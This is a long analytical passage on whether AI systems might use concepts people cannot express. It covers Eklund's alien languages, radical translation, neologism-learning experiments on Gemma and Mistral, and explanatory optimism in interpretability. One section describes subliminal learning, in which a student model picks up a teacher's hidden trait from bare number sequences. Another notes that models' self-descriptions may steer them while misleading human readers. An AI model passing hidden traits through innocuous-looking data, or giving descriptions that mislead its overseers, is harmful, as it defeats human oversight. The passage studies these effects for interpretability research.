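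A language could add new kinds of expression to the familiar ones, or it could lack the familiar ones altogether. Eklund calls a language of the second kind thoroughly alien and illustrates it with a story about an explorer who returns from a distant planet. The planet's inhabitants have advanced science and technology, but their language has no nouns, verbs or adjectives, nor anything that we could rewrite as names and predicates. The explorer teaches some of them a human language, and they learn when to use its sentences. But they cannot believe that the sentences are true, because reality would then have to contain objects with properties.

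Eklund's sense of "alien" is about structure, so whether a language is alien doesn't determine whether people can understand it. Predicate logic is alien relative to propositional logic, yet students learn it in a few weeks. Eklund also grants that a predicate could be so much like "grue" that people could not learn it in practice, and it still wouldn't make a language alien. "Grue" itself has a short English definition, whereas Cappelen and Dever's cause has, by stipulation, no English equivalent of any length. A model concept could therefore have an ordinary structure and still be much harder to explain than "grue".

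Eklund also thinks that contents without truth conditions need not be especially strange. Some philosophers, the expressivists, think that moral sentences have no truth conditions. In their view, "stealing is wrong" doesn't describe anything but expresses an attitude to stealing, as "ouch" expresses pain. They may be mistaken, but their theory is easy to understand. It would be much stranger if a language described the world, as ordinary statements do, but its descriptions were neither true nor false.

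Philosophers have often assumed that no such language is possible. David Lewis wrote that "semantics with no treatment of truth conditions is not semantics". He also held that a community uses a language when its members habitually try to say only what is true in that language and trust one another to do so. Eklund replies that Lewis was considering only familiar languages. Another community's statements might be related to some other standard, truth\*, as ours are related to truth. Provability is a possible example, since philosophers who distinguish it from truth have still tried to explain meaning in terms of it.

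### Is it a representation, and is it really strange?

It is easy to make up a language that looks alien. For any such example, Eklund asks whether it represents anything at all (the representation issue) and whether it is strange in its content or only in its appearance (the alienness issue).

Eklund's main illustration is "Socrates Plato". Frank Ramsey observed in the 1920s that nothing rules out statements made up entirely of expressions of one type. The philosopher Peter Sullivan comments that we can make no sense of "Socrates Plato" as a sentence, and that a type of expression that did combine with itself in this way would belong to thought "altogether alien to us". But Eklund thinks we can easily make sense of it by adopting the convention that writing two names side by side means that their bearers stand in some particular relation, such as identity. "Socrates Plato" then means that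 Socrates is Plato, which is false but easy to understand. Similarly, "mortal senile wise" could mean that something is mortal, senile and wise. These sentences have clear truth conditions, so they pass the test of representation, but they fail the test of alienness.

Agustín Rayo invented a language that raises both questions. Its basic symbols all belong to a single category, and strings of them correspond systematically to sets of possible worlds (ways the world might be). A string could therefore correspond to all the situations in which snow is white, even though no symbol in it refers to snow or attributes whiteness to anything. Someone might object that such a match is too easy to produce, and that it doesn't by itself make a string a representation. Even if it does, the language might turn out to be less alien than it looks, as "Socrates Plato" did.

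Any supposed example of an alien language may be a familiar language in disguise, a worry Eklund calls the disguise objection. Someone who offers an alien sentence can explain it in English, which suggests that the sentence was not alien, or in the alien language, which leaves listeners wondering whether it means anything. Eklund thinks this makes it difficult to argue from examples, but he does not consider it a good argument that alien languages are impossible. That seems fair, because someone who spoke only an alien language would have the same difficulty explaining it to us.

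How to settle the two issues depends on what makes something a representation, and Eklund sketches some options. A superficialist would accept that any system we can match with sets of possible worlds represents something, and that surface differences are enough to make it alien. Others would start from metaphysics and ask what kinds of content exist. If all the simplest contents consist of objects with properties or relations, no sentence can have simple content of any other kind. A third option is to look at how the language's users think. If a speaker of the "Socrates Plato" language has to think "Socrates is related to Plato" to understand it, the language is only superficially strange, but if the speaker's thoughts also consist of nothing but names side by side, it may be alien. Eklund is not sure about this last option, but it would give interpretability researchers something to look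 for, because the answer would depend on how a system processes its sentences.

According to Mahant's (2025) review of Eklund's book *Alien Structure*, Eklund holds that maps differ from sentences in their parts and layout but may express the same kind of content. Mahant argues that if very different symbols can carry familiar content, familiar symbols might also carry alien content, and we can inspect only the symbols. To tell whether the content is familiar or alien, we would need a way to work it out from a community's conventions and cognitive abilities. This problem is at least as serious for neural networks, because researchers can measure activations exactly and still need a theory of what content, if any, those activations carry.

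Eklund believes that alien languages are possible but doesn't base this on any example, since each may turn out to be a familiar language in disguise. He mainly argues by asking "why not?" and replying to particular attempts to rule such languages out. Mahant's review quotes him as saying it would be "a miracle" if all possible languages were found among familiar ones. This is close to Hofweber's suggestion that only luck could make human thought fit every fact. The argument gives us some reason to expect that alien languages are possible, but not that any particular system has one. Anyone who accepts Filcheva's argument that truths cannot have a form beyond our grasp has an answer to Eklund's question.

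### Why translation might fail

W. V. Quine and Davidson studied radical translation, in which an interpreter with no dictionary or bilingual helper must work out an unfamiliar language from what its speakers do and when they speak. Cappelen and Dever give two reasons to doubt that this method would always produce a translation when applied to an AI system.

The method may work as it should and still yield no translation. We might recognize that some beings are intelligent, have beliefs and desires, and are sorting objects into groups, yet find that none of our categories groups the objects as theirs do. Davidson thought that in such a case we could never tell an unfamiliar concept from a set of odd beliefs. With the data-mining system, though, we can at least check whether the people it flags keep dying young while the others don't. If they do, it is hard to attribute the whole sorting to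 error, even if nobody can say what the flagged people have in common.

Cappelen and Dever give more weight to the other reason, which is that AI systems may lack what radical translation starts from: a speaker's beliefs and desires, rational actions or knowledge. For instance, an interpreter assumes that someone who points at a rabbit and calls out believes that there is a rabbit. Cappelen and Dever expect that current AI systems have nothing like desires, and only something loosely analogous to beliefs. They add that a substitute for the method might use the system's relation to us, since people build such tools to satisfy human desires.

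This reason is hard to reconcile with the rest of *Going Whole Hog*. Cappelen and Dever argue there that ChatGPT has beliefs, desires and goals, but they repeat the passage about systems that lack them in a chapter they describe as speculative. If the book's main thesis is correct, ChatGPT has the beliefs and desires that radical translation relies on, and the only remaining worry is that some of its categories may not match ours. The worry about missing beliefs and desires would still apply to simpler systems, such as the data-mining program in their example.

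### Learning from examples and building bridges

If a content is alien only because we lack a predicate for it, people might learn it from examples, much as children learn "dog" when someone points out dogs. This would be enough for the undetected disease. It might also work for the cause that cuts across our categories, if people who saw enough flagged cases learned to recognize new ones. But a pupil shown a thousand green stones before 2030 could not tell from them whether the teacher's word means green or grue. Cappelen and Dever accept that people may be unable to learn the rule for new cases from any number of examples.

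In that case they suggest bridging, or finding a content of our own that corresponds to the alien one well enough for the purpose. The easiest bridge is similarity. Two people who talk about Aristotle probably don't think of him in exactly the same way, but they understand each other because their ideas are close. Doctors might find that "infection" roughly fits what the data-mining system tracks. Closeness is easiest to measure when both contents are predicates, since we can count the cases in which they agree.

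Other ways to bridge the gap rely on content that we and the system share. A verbal description of a painting conveys some of what the painting shows and leaves some out. Similarly, if the system's content is richer than ours, we might still grasp the part that overlaps. If its content is poorer, we can match it with a group of our finer distinctions. This could help with some of the strange maps, as long as they still showed something we could also describe, such as which places lie close together.

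When an AI system's contents are neither similar to ours nor overlap with them, Cappelen and Dever propose matching the two by role. They model this on the disagreement between expressivists and other philosophers. "Ouch" expresses pain without reporting it, so "I am in pain" isn't a translation. But a listener who always hears "ouch" as "I am in pain" will communicate fairly well with the speaker, because the two play many of the same roles in conversation. Matching by role is the only one of these methods that clearly works for outputs with no truth conditions.

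Cappelen and Dever imagine an AI system that guides the world economy. Its outputs stand for probability distributions over sets of strategies in certain games, which it plays internally and against other systems. People have no everyday content like this. But they can judge the system by how well it guides the economy, and Cappelen and Dever argue that its outputs count as contents because they make sense of the system as something we can judge in this way. This requirement excludes arbitrary claims about content, such as the claim that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing because rocks get their meanings from the position of their quartz crystals. We have no reason to believe this, since nothing about the crystals would let them play any of the roles that content plays.

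Matching concepts by role could also matter for safety. If a system had no concept of harm, people couldn't simply instruct it never to harm anyone, but they could look for a concept in the system that depends on facts about human flourishing and use that instead. Matching by role requires a description of what content is for, however, and Cappelen and Dever admit that theirs relies on human activities such as explaining what people do and changing what they believe. They suggest replacing it with a more general description but expect this to be difficult. Even a successful match would give us only a substitute for the system's concept, so we could work with the economic system without ever thinking the thoughts its outputs express.

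### Borrowing the system's own terms

People could try to acquire the alien content itself instead of looking for a substitute. Cappelen and Dever call this integration. The simplest method is deference, in which we let the system determine what our new word means. They use the made-up word "gloobish" to distinguish two forms of deference.

In semantic deference, a word's meaning includes a reference to the system, so "gloobish" means "has whatever feature the system picks out when its red light flashes". Anyone can introduce such a word, but doing so achieves very little. We could likewise stipulate that "iliadic" means whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean in Greek, and we would know no more Greek than before. Pruss's "Xyzzies" was much the same kind of word for everyone except its inventor.

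In metasemantic deference, the system fixes the meaning of a word without being part of that meaning. If the system picks out a property P, then "gloobish" means P. People often defer to each other this way. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms because other speakers can tell them apart. It is less clear that we can defer to a machine, since deferring to someone may involve respecting them as knowing more about the subject, and an AI system may not know anything in the ordinary sense. Human deference may also be unable to bring meanings into our language from a very different kind of language. We might acquire the system's words just by interacting with it for long enough if they get their meaning from their causes, but we might not be able to if they get it from conventions of truthfulness and trust, since the system may be unable to take part in such conventions.

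Metasemantic deference looks promising when we only lack a predicate, as when Hofweber's friendly alien gives us a word for an unfamiliar property. Philosophers disagree about whether it works for expressions of unfamiliar logical categories. Suppose we stipulate that our word F refers to whatever a word in the angels' alien language refers to. Eklund replies that we still don't represent the thing as the angels do, since we can describe it in our language but cannot present it. For example, if we let the letter "A" mean the same as "Socrates is wise", "A" will be true in the same circumstances but won't present an object and its property.

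Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, defends a more ambitious kind of borrowing. We could stipulate that the crossbar of the "A" stands for Socrates and the rest of the letter for being wise, so that "A" displays the structure after all. Similarly, we could stipulate that F has whatever features of logical form make the angels' word a better picture of reality. Richardson concedes that such stipulations may be difficult or impossible in practice, and argues only that nothing rules them out in principle. But it is hard to see what speakers would gain from this, since they would have no idea which form F had acquired.

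Richardson in effect agrees, but locates the difference in understanding rather than language. People who know that an angel's sentence means X understand it indirectly. To understand it directly, they would have to entertain X themselves on hearing the sentence, as English speakers do when they hear that the cat is on the mat. Richardson proposes to call a language alien if understanding it directly takes mental abilities that people don't use for familiar languages. This correctly identifies the limits of deference. A researcher who reads that a patient is gloobish may know exactly which property the word refers to and how the system detects it, and still be unable to think of the patient in that way.

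### Do present systems have alien languages?

Eklund takes seriously one argument that the content of AI systems might differ from ours. Gabe Dupre, following Noam Chomsky, holds that people learn language with the help of inborn structures specific to language. Deep learning, the method behind current AI, instead uses general-purpose learning to reproduce observable data. If Dupre is right, a language model may produce English sentences very differently from how people do. Its sentences might then be the reverse of "Socrates Plato", familiar on the surface and alien underneath. They might have structure only in the sense that the strings in Rayo's language do.

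Eklund considers this speculation very uncertain. Two systems can work differently inside and still produce sentences with the same meaning and structure, and Eklund allows that this may be the most reasonable view of current models. The speculation also relies on something like the idea that structure depends on the user's mind, which Eklund finds shaky. A model's sentences follow rules about which kinds of expression can go together, and nothing prevents a general-purpose learner from learning English with its actual structure. Dupre's starting point is also controversial, since opponents of Chomsky treat the success of language models as evidence that nobody needs inborn linguistic structures. Eklund finds it more plausible that an alien language could arise if AI systems developed a language of their own, because there would be no reason to expect it to be structured like human languages.

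These doubts concern the sentences a system produces or might invent. But a model could write ordinary English and still use distinctions in its activations that nobody can put into words. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) propose looking for a possible sign of this, an internal pattern that stays the same across experiments while the labels people give it keep changing.

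The table below is this report's own comparison, and the signs it lists are suggestive at best. A case's logical category doesn't determine how inexpressible it is. Some new predicates may be impossible for anyone to learn, while people may be able to learn a new kind of expression. Kukla's grades apply to facts, so they don't strictly apply to a representation that is neither true nor false.

| What our language lacks | Possible sign | Possible remedy | Nearest of Kukla's grades |
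|---|---|---|---|
| A name for an undetected disease | Doctors examine the flagged cases and find a common cause of a familiar kind | A new word, learned from examples | Weak ineffability |
| A predicate for a cause that cuts across our categories | The sorting makes good predictions and the internal pattern is stable, but people's labels for it keep changing | Examples; a similar or overlapping human concept; deference to the system | Weak if people can learn the predicate, human if nobody ever could |
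| Expressions of an unfamiliar logical category, as in the strange maps | People can act on the output successfully, but lose something whenever they restate it in terms of objects and properties | Shared parts, if any; a human content with the same role; deference, though Eklund and Richardson disagree about how much it achieves | Weak if people can learn to use the expressions, human if nobody ever could |
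| Representations that are neither true nor false | The output helps with a task, but nobody can say what would make it true | A human content with the same role | None strictly; human is the nearest if nobody could ever use the representations |

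## The view that new words would close the gap

When a language lacks only a word for a concept, its speakers can add one. Hewitt and colleagues base a research programme on this idea in their 2025 position paper. They start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, and infer that interpretability is a communication problem. People need to tell a model which human concepts they mean and find out which concepts the model uses. Since people coin words when they have this problem with one another, Hewitt and colleagues propose two kinds of new words, one to teach a model human concepts and one to let people refer to the model's concepts.

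### Three problems

People and models may have different concepts, as move 37 seems to suggest. Without a word for such a concept, people would need a paragraph or a book to explain it each time it came up. Chess players discuss games with words like "fork" and "pin", which they developed over many shared games, and Hewitt and colleagues expect discussion of AlphaZero's play to need a similar vocabulary. Their claim is modest, since a word lets people refer to a concept they may still not understand.

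Researchers also have to choose a level of abstraction. The full list of calculations behind an output is exact but explains very little. "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a positional advantage" is easy to grasp but too vague to help anyone control the program. Hewitt and colleagues think ordinary language deals with this by selection. Nobody has a word for the exact position of the chairs around their table, because they would hardly ever use it, and few words are as general as "thing", which tells a listener almost nothing. The words that stay in use mostly fall in between, like the fairly precise "doomscroll" or the vaguer "vibe". This gives some reason to hope that words for model concepts would also settle at a useful level, but only if many people used them and dropped the bad ones. A word that a researcher has just trained into a model hasn't been through that process.

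The third problem is confirmation bias. Researchers want to find human-like concepts in networks, so they tend to find them. Hewitt and colleagues ask why, if researchers had already found a model's high-level concept of safety, the safety teams at leading laboratories would not be using it. They propose new labels, such as sentiment_M for whatever the "sentiment neuron" tracks. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) raises the same concern and accepts that new structure may need new words. It compares the problem to topic modelling, a technique that groups words into supposed topics, where people's labels have made arbitrary clusters seem meaningful. An unfamiliar label guards against reading human concepts into a model, but readers may assume that sentiment_M names one definite, unfamiliar concept when it could name a familiar concept or a jumble.

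### Why the learner has to be close

A neologism must also be within the learner's reach. Hewitt and colleagues take this condition from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who described a zone between what a learner can do alone and what they can do with help. They say this is why the researchers studying AlphaZero tried to teach its ideas to chess champions, whose zone was more likely to include those ideas.

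The condition limits how much new words could help, because nobody would learn anything from a word for a concept outside everybody's zone. Hewitt and colleagues complain that researchers who break a network into components choose those components without regard to what people can learn. Their own method has much the same weakness, because it finds whatever numbers make the model behave in the desired way, whether or not anyone could learn the corresponding concept.

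### How to train a word

Each token in a language model's vocabulary has an embedding, the list of numbers that stands for it when it enters the network. Hewitt and colleagues add a new token, w, to the vocabulary and give it a starting embedding, either random or copied from an existing word. They then put w into ordinary prompts, such as "Give me a w answer". For each prompt x they collect a chosen answer y_c, which shows the concept, and a rejected answer y_r, which doesn't. Finally they freeze all the model's weights and adjust only the new embedding, E_w, in small steps that reduce the average loss over the dataset D:

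min over E_w of 𝔼_D [ L(x, y_c, y_r) ]

The loss L is a number that falls as the model comes to prefer the chosen answers. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, write out the version that most of these experiments use. If p is the probability that the model gives an answer with the current embedding, and p₀ the probability that the original model gives it, then

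L = −log σ(β[(log p(y_c|x) − log p(y_r|x)) − (log p₀(y_c|x) − log p₀(y_r|x))]) − log σ(β[log p(y_c|x) − log p₀(y_c|x)])

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how sharply the loss reacts (Park and colleagues use 0.2). The first term falls when the chosen answer's log-probability rises relative to the rejected one's, compared with the original model. The second falls when the chosen answer itself becomes more probable. Suppose the original model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −40, and training changes these to −42 and −45. The difference between them has shifted by 13 in favour of the chosen answer, whose own log-probability has risen by 8, so the loss drops from about 1.39 to 0.26.

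Because the weights never change, the model behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent. Soft prompting, an older technique, also trains embeddings, but it adds them to the start of every input. With a neologism, the user chooses when to include it and can combine it with other words, as in "not w" or "w but short". In Park and colleagues' replication, training one word required adjusting 4,096 numbers, compared with about 3.4 million for a standard method of light retraining.

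To teach a model a human concept, researchers choose pairs of answers that show what they want. To learn one of the model's concepts, they choose pairs that differ in a way that affects the model but that they don't yet understand. They then use the new word in prompts and try to work out what it means.

### Length, variety and a model's own idea of "good"

The position paper's experiments use Gemma, an open language model from Google, and LIMA, a collection of about a thousand varied instructions. In the first experiment, Hewitt and colleagues asked for answers of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words and replaced the word "ensure" in the request with a new token. On instructions outside the training data, the original model never met the length limits, but with the trained token it met them much more often.

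Another new word stood for variety. To make the training data, the team gave a stronger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, up to four of its own earlier answers to an instruction and had it write a different one. They labeled the newest answer as chosen and the one before it as rejected. The team then had Gemma guess a whole number from 1 to 9. Random guessing has a 1 − (8/9)ⁿ chance of finding a given number within n guesses, which is 69% for ten guesses and over 99% for forty. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so a hundred guesses found the number only about 20% of the time. The new word made the guesses far more varied, although Gemma had learned it from open-ended instructions, a very different kind of task.

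Both words stand for human concepts that English already expresses. The instruction "Write between 600 and 1,000 words" is clear, and Gemma didn't follow it. The experiments show that a trained word can be a better instruction than an English sentence, but they didn't involve any concept that English can't express.

The third experiment runs in the other direction, from model to human. Hewitt and colleagues sampled several answers to each instruction from Gemma, had Gemma score them, and used the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers as the chosen and rejected ones in the training data. They then asked for answers that were "extremely" good in the new sense, or "extremely not" good, and had Gemma score fifty of each. The averages were 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5. The difference may be small partly because Gemma gives a 4 to almost everything. The "good" tiramisu recipe was effusive. For the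 "not good" one, Gemma refused to give a recipe and warned about hazardous ingredients, although the training data had never included the word with "not". Gemma often scored refusals lowest.

That is a real finding about what Gemma treats as a good answer, and it can be stated in one English sentence. Someone could probably have found it without training a new word, by sorting Gemma's answers by score and reading the highest and lowest.

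### Asking the model what its word means

A trained embedding is a list of numbers, so people need a way to find out what it means. Looking up the nearest ordinary word doesn't work well. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) showed that soft prompts can perform within 2% of the best available one while their nearest words spell out an arbitrary text, even the definition of a contradictory task. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, had more success drawing a description out of the model as it processed the soft prompt. The descriptions became more accurate as the prompts got better at their tasks.

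Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, simply asked. They taught a small model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, seven new words, each from 2,100 examples. The model then answered twelve questions about each word, such as what "w responses" are like, and a stronger model condensed its replies into one instruction. To test the instruction, the team put it into the prompt in place of the word and checked whether the answers changed in the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation. The score is the share of the distance covered between the model's usual behaviour and the training data:

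(score with the word or description − usual score) / (training-data score − usual score)

For example, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the single-sentence training data averaged 1.2, so a description that brought the average down to about 22 would score 50%. A score above 100% means the answers went further than the training data.

| What the training answers had in common | New word | Model's long description | Best one-word synonym |
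|---|---|---|---|
| Very long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| A single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong information | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Surprisingly, the model could describe these words even though nobody had trained it on descriptions of them. When asked about the word for wrong answers, it wrote that such answers show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

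The scores probably overstate how well the descriptions capture the words. The description that scored 127% is an instruction to reply with a randomly selected word or a string of characters. The training answers were factually wrong or otherwise flawed replies to real questions, but gibberish also counts as wrong, so a description can score well without capturing what the word was trained to mean. The replies behind that description were very uneven. One was a promise to be "friendly and helpful", and another was a set of instructions for a philosophical chatbot named Zenith. For the word trained on frequent "like", the team suspects that the stronger model relied on how often "like" appeared in the replies rather than on their descriptions of the word.

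A more basic limit is that the team produced the training answers for all seven words with English instructions, such as "Flatter the user in your answer as much as possible." A good English description was therefore available from the start, and the model's task was to recover it. Success at this doesn't show whether a model could describe a concept for which no English instruction exists.

A later experiment in the same study tested something closer to such a concept. The team trained three words together, one for short answers, one for answers with many numbers, and one for answers to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. Nobody has fully explained in English what makes a text probable to Gemini. With the third word, 67% of Gemma's answers met the probability criterion, compared with 28% when the prompt gave five examples instead. When the team asked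 for all three properties at once, the combined score was 0.48 with the new words and 0.39 with examples. Gemma had learned something about the probabilities Gemini assigns that it could use in combination with other words. But Hewitt and colleagues tested only whether the word worked, and did not ask Gemma what it meant.

### "Lack" and other odd synonyms

The idea of plug-in evaluation came from an accident. The team had trained a word on single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for ten synonyms. Gemma's reply falsely described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed "lack" as the second synonym. This seemed wrong, but when the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its recipe for tiramisu became "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." "Lack" also shortened the median answer from Gemini-2.5-Flash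 from 37 sentences to 4. In a blog post, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt adds that asking Gemma for a single-sentence answer does not produce the same terse tone, so "lack" seems to describe the new word better than the researchers' own label did.

Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Asking Gemma for an "unrivaled" answer makes it flatter the user, which closes 25% of the gap. The word "nonfunctional" makes it more likely to refuse.

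Some of the other odd synonyms seem to partly reflect the word each embedding started from. The word trained on frequent "like" began with the embedding of "single", and Gemma gave its synonyms as "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone", none of which had much effect. The word for wrong answers also began as "single" and yielded "small", "tiny", "little" and "mini". The word for short answers began as "accurate" and yielded "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports something similar in a model that handles images and text. When asked about trained tokens out of context, the model usually took them for the blank space they had started as. In a simple arithmetic test, its descriptions became reliable, and often exact, when the question kept the context in which the tokens had been trained.

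This doesn't explain "lack", since the team says that embedding started from a word with almost no meaning. But "lack" may be less unusual than it seems. In the same study, asking Gemma for a "text" answer cut the average to 17.7 sentences, nearly as much as "lack" did, while asking for a "record" answer changed nothing. Comparing "lack" with many random words would show how unusual it is.

If machine-only synonyms are real, they support the premise that models and people use concepts differently, even when they use the same English words. They also make the models' descriptions harder to trust. A description might steer a model perfectly because its words mean something different to the model than to us, and a person who read it would be misled. Plug-in evaluation can't detect this problem because it tests descriptions only on models.

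### Replications and later work

Park and colleagues repeated the method on a different model, Mistral 7B, with one new word for answers of under fifty words and another for answers suited to young schoolchildren. The first closed 95.5% of the gap and the second 69.2%. The English instructions that had produced the training data closed 94.8% and 85.7%, so plain English did about as well for short answers and clearly better for child-friendly ones. A main attraction of words is that people can combine them, but when the prompt included both new words, the score for child-friendliness fell to 23.4%.

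In the replication, Mistral was asked to describe child-friendly answers and produced the words "mutexpoitary" and "poornessily", defining the second as making things simple and easy to understand for everyone. Park and colleagues think these were more likely failed attempts to write the new token, which the model had hardly ever had to produce, than words it had coined for its own concepts.

*Skill Neologisms* (2026) trains new tokens for procedures instead of styles of answer. These tokens could be combined with skills outside their training data, and tokens trained separately worked together without further training. Park and colleagues had less success with combination. However, the tests in *Skill Neologisms* used skills with clear definitions, and training such tokens can be unstable.

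The best evidence that a model can report something people couldn't have guessed comes from work on subliminal learning. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats and have it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those sequences may come to love cats too, although they contain no mention of cats. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) trained a soft prompt on such numbers and asked the same model to put the prompt into words. The model sometimes answered with stock phrases such as "You are a helpful assistant", so they searched, sentence by sentence, for the wording that best predicted the data. The result named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Seven other methods, which searched for a text prompt without first asking the model to describe a soft prompt, never named the right animal.

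No reader could have got "cats" from the numbers, so here the description gave people information they lacked. But the trait wasn't an alien concept, since it began as an English sentence in the teacher's instructions. In the blog post, Hewitt acknowledges that nobody has worked out when self-description succeeds, and wonders whether it might be rarer for tasks that depend less on particular words. A new word would be most useful for those tasks.

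### Would existing words do?

One objection to this view is that people often extend their knowledge without new words, by combining old ones in longer descriptions, and that we can't understand what we can't describe. Hewitt and colleagues concede that it may be possible to describe any concept in natural language, though the description might be long and cumbersome. They reply that new words are more convenient. If we had to describe a house every time we wanted to mention one, communication would be slow, and we couldn't form words like "houseboat" or "courthouse".

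The concession makes the gap the mildest kind of inexpressibility, in which a language lacks only a word. Strictly, if a long description is possible, the gap doesn't even meet Kukla's definition of weak ineffability. "We can't understand AI using our existing vocabulary" then means something like "it would be very laborious". This weaker claim still matters, because people think better with short names for complicated things, and most of mathematics would be unreadable without them. But such a name abbreviates a description, which somebody has to find first.

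A description could also be too long to read in a lifetime, a case of what Kukla calls unexecutability. A word for the concept would then be more than a convenience, but people would have to learn it from examples, if they could learn it at all, because nobody could finish reading its definition.

The position paper does not always keep to the lowest grade. When it argues against the idea that larger models will automatically come to share our concepts, it predicts that people will be unable to reason about adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a network fail. If that is right, a new word for whatever the network is responding to won't help.

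Hewitt and colleagues also answer researchers who want more detail instead of new words. They reply that a complete map of a model's features and circuits might not bring understanding, since biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still don't understand the worm. They also argue that no level is obviously the right one for an exact account of the mechanism, since one could go on from circuits to silicon to atoms. Both are reasonable arguments for abstraction, but a description in ordinary English can be abstract too.

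A harder problem is that the model, rather than the person, learns the new word in all these experiments. The model acquires an embedding that it can use in new sentences, while the person gets a label and a record of what happens when the label appears in a prompt. Neologism training achieves what Pierucci and colleagues call designation, meaning that it identifies the representation researchers are talking about without interpreting it. The label can be accurate and useful even if its user understands it no better than Pruss's listener understands "Xyzzies".

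Self-description is supposed to supply the missing understanding, but it uses existing English. If it works, as with the love of cats, the sceptic can say that old words were enough. Otherwise, people are left with a word they can use but don't understand. Hewitt and colleagues could answer that people might learn the word from examples of its use. The new word would then have given them a new concept. This would be easy to check by showing people answers with and without the property and seeing whether they can sort new ones correctly, but none of the neologism experiments tried it.

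## The view that everything important in a model can be understood

The neologism experiments gave people words for features without showing them what the features represent. Many interpretability researchers expect that good explanations will eventually provide that understanding. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) states this expectation as a conjecture, the principle of explanatory optimism, which implies that people can learn whatever machines discover. If the conjecture is false, people may come to depend on knowledge that nobody understands.

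### The principle and its alien concepts

The strong form of the principle is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligent system if the system has "implicit explanatory knowledge" and belongs to "some explanatory complexity class". The weak form covers only most of the important behaviour. Roughly, a network has explanatory knowledge if it has learned general structure that it can apply to new cases, instead of just memorising answers. An explanatory complexity class would be a group of minds with equal power to explain things, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the exact definition to future work. The definition matters because, if the class contained only systems that people can understand, the principle would be trivially true and we could learn nothing from it about any real network.

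Ayonrinde and Jaburi write C_M for the concepts a machine understands and C_H for those a human understands. The concepts that only the machine understands are C_M \ C_H, the same region as M−H in Kim's diagram. People may learn many of these with effort or a good explanation, as they did with high-low frequency detectors. The alien concepts, C_A, are the part of C_M \ C_H that matters to the model's computation and that nobody can effectively translate into human terms. Explanatory optimism is the claim that few or none of the concepts vital to a model's behaviour are alien.

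Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe alien concepts as both untranslatable into human concepts and fundamentally incomprehensible to humans, but a concept could be untranslatable and still be comprehensible. People learn some things that they can't translate into anything they already know, such as the taste of a mango. Similarly, they might be able to learn a model's concept from examples even if they couldn't describe it in existing terms. An optimist could therefore accept any number of untranslatable concepts that people can learn, and still believe that everything important in a model can be understood.

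Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that they "provide no arguments for the truth" of the principle. They argue that mechanistic interpretability, the search for step-by-step causal explanations of what happens inside a network, depends on it. If researchers can't understand most of a model's concepts, it isn't clear how they could proceed. That dependence is a good reason to investigate the principle, but not evidence that it is true. Some interpretability research could continue without the principle. Barez and colleagues distinguish "ambitious" interpretability, which aims to understand the mechanisms completely, from a "pragmatic" kind that aims at useful interventions. Researchers who only want to switch off a harmful behaviour may just need to identify the right feature, without interpreting it.

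Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for a weaker claim, that networks contain explanations for people to find. They adapt the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that it would be a miracle if scientific theories successfully predicted new observations without being at least roughly true. Networks also do well on new cases, so their internal structure presumably corresponds to something in the world. This makes it less likely that a successful network is just a collection of tricks that happen to work. But it doesn't follow that people can understand what the network has learned, because they may also be unable to understand some of the world's structure.

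### Are people universal explainers?

The best-known argument for optimism is in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that any mind can explain. Deutsch models this idea on the universal computer. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and proved that one such machine can carry out the computation of any other, given a description of it. A phone is much slower than a supercomputer, but with enough time and storage it could compute everything the supercomputer can. If explanation works the same way, a superior mind might think faster and remember more than we do, but it couldn't have an idea we could never grasp.

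The analogy holds for computation. With enough paper and patience, a person could carry out every multiplication and addition in a neural network, and so reproduce anything it computes. The optimist can therefore reply to Hofweber's squirrel example that people, unlike squirrels, can follow any set of written instructions. People may have crossed a threshold beyond which the only further gains are in speed and memory.

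However, reproducing a computation is different from understanding it. A clerk who worked through GPT-2 XL by hand would get the right probabilities for the next token and still not know what neuron 25:20 responds to. Turing defined exactly what it means for one machine to simulate another and showed how to build a universal machine, but nobody has defined as exactly what it means for one mind to explain another, or proved that any mind is universal in this sense. Fodor and Chomsky's view that human minds can entertain only some hypotheses is compatible with everything Turing proved, since a person might be able to run any program on paper and still be unable to think of the idea behind it.

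### Why different minds might share concepts

Optimists can also hope that people and machines will share most of their concepts because they deal with the same world. In 2021, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth set out a version of this idea called the natural abstraction hypothesis. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but we can predict most of its effects on its surroundings from a few numbers, such as its temperature and pressure. Wentworth conjectured that most physical systems have short summaries like these and that very different minds will learn roughly the same ones. He also conjectured that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought.

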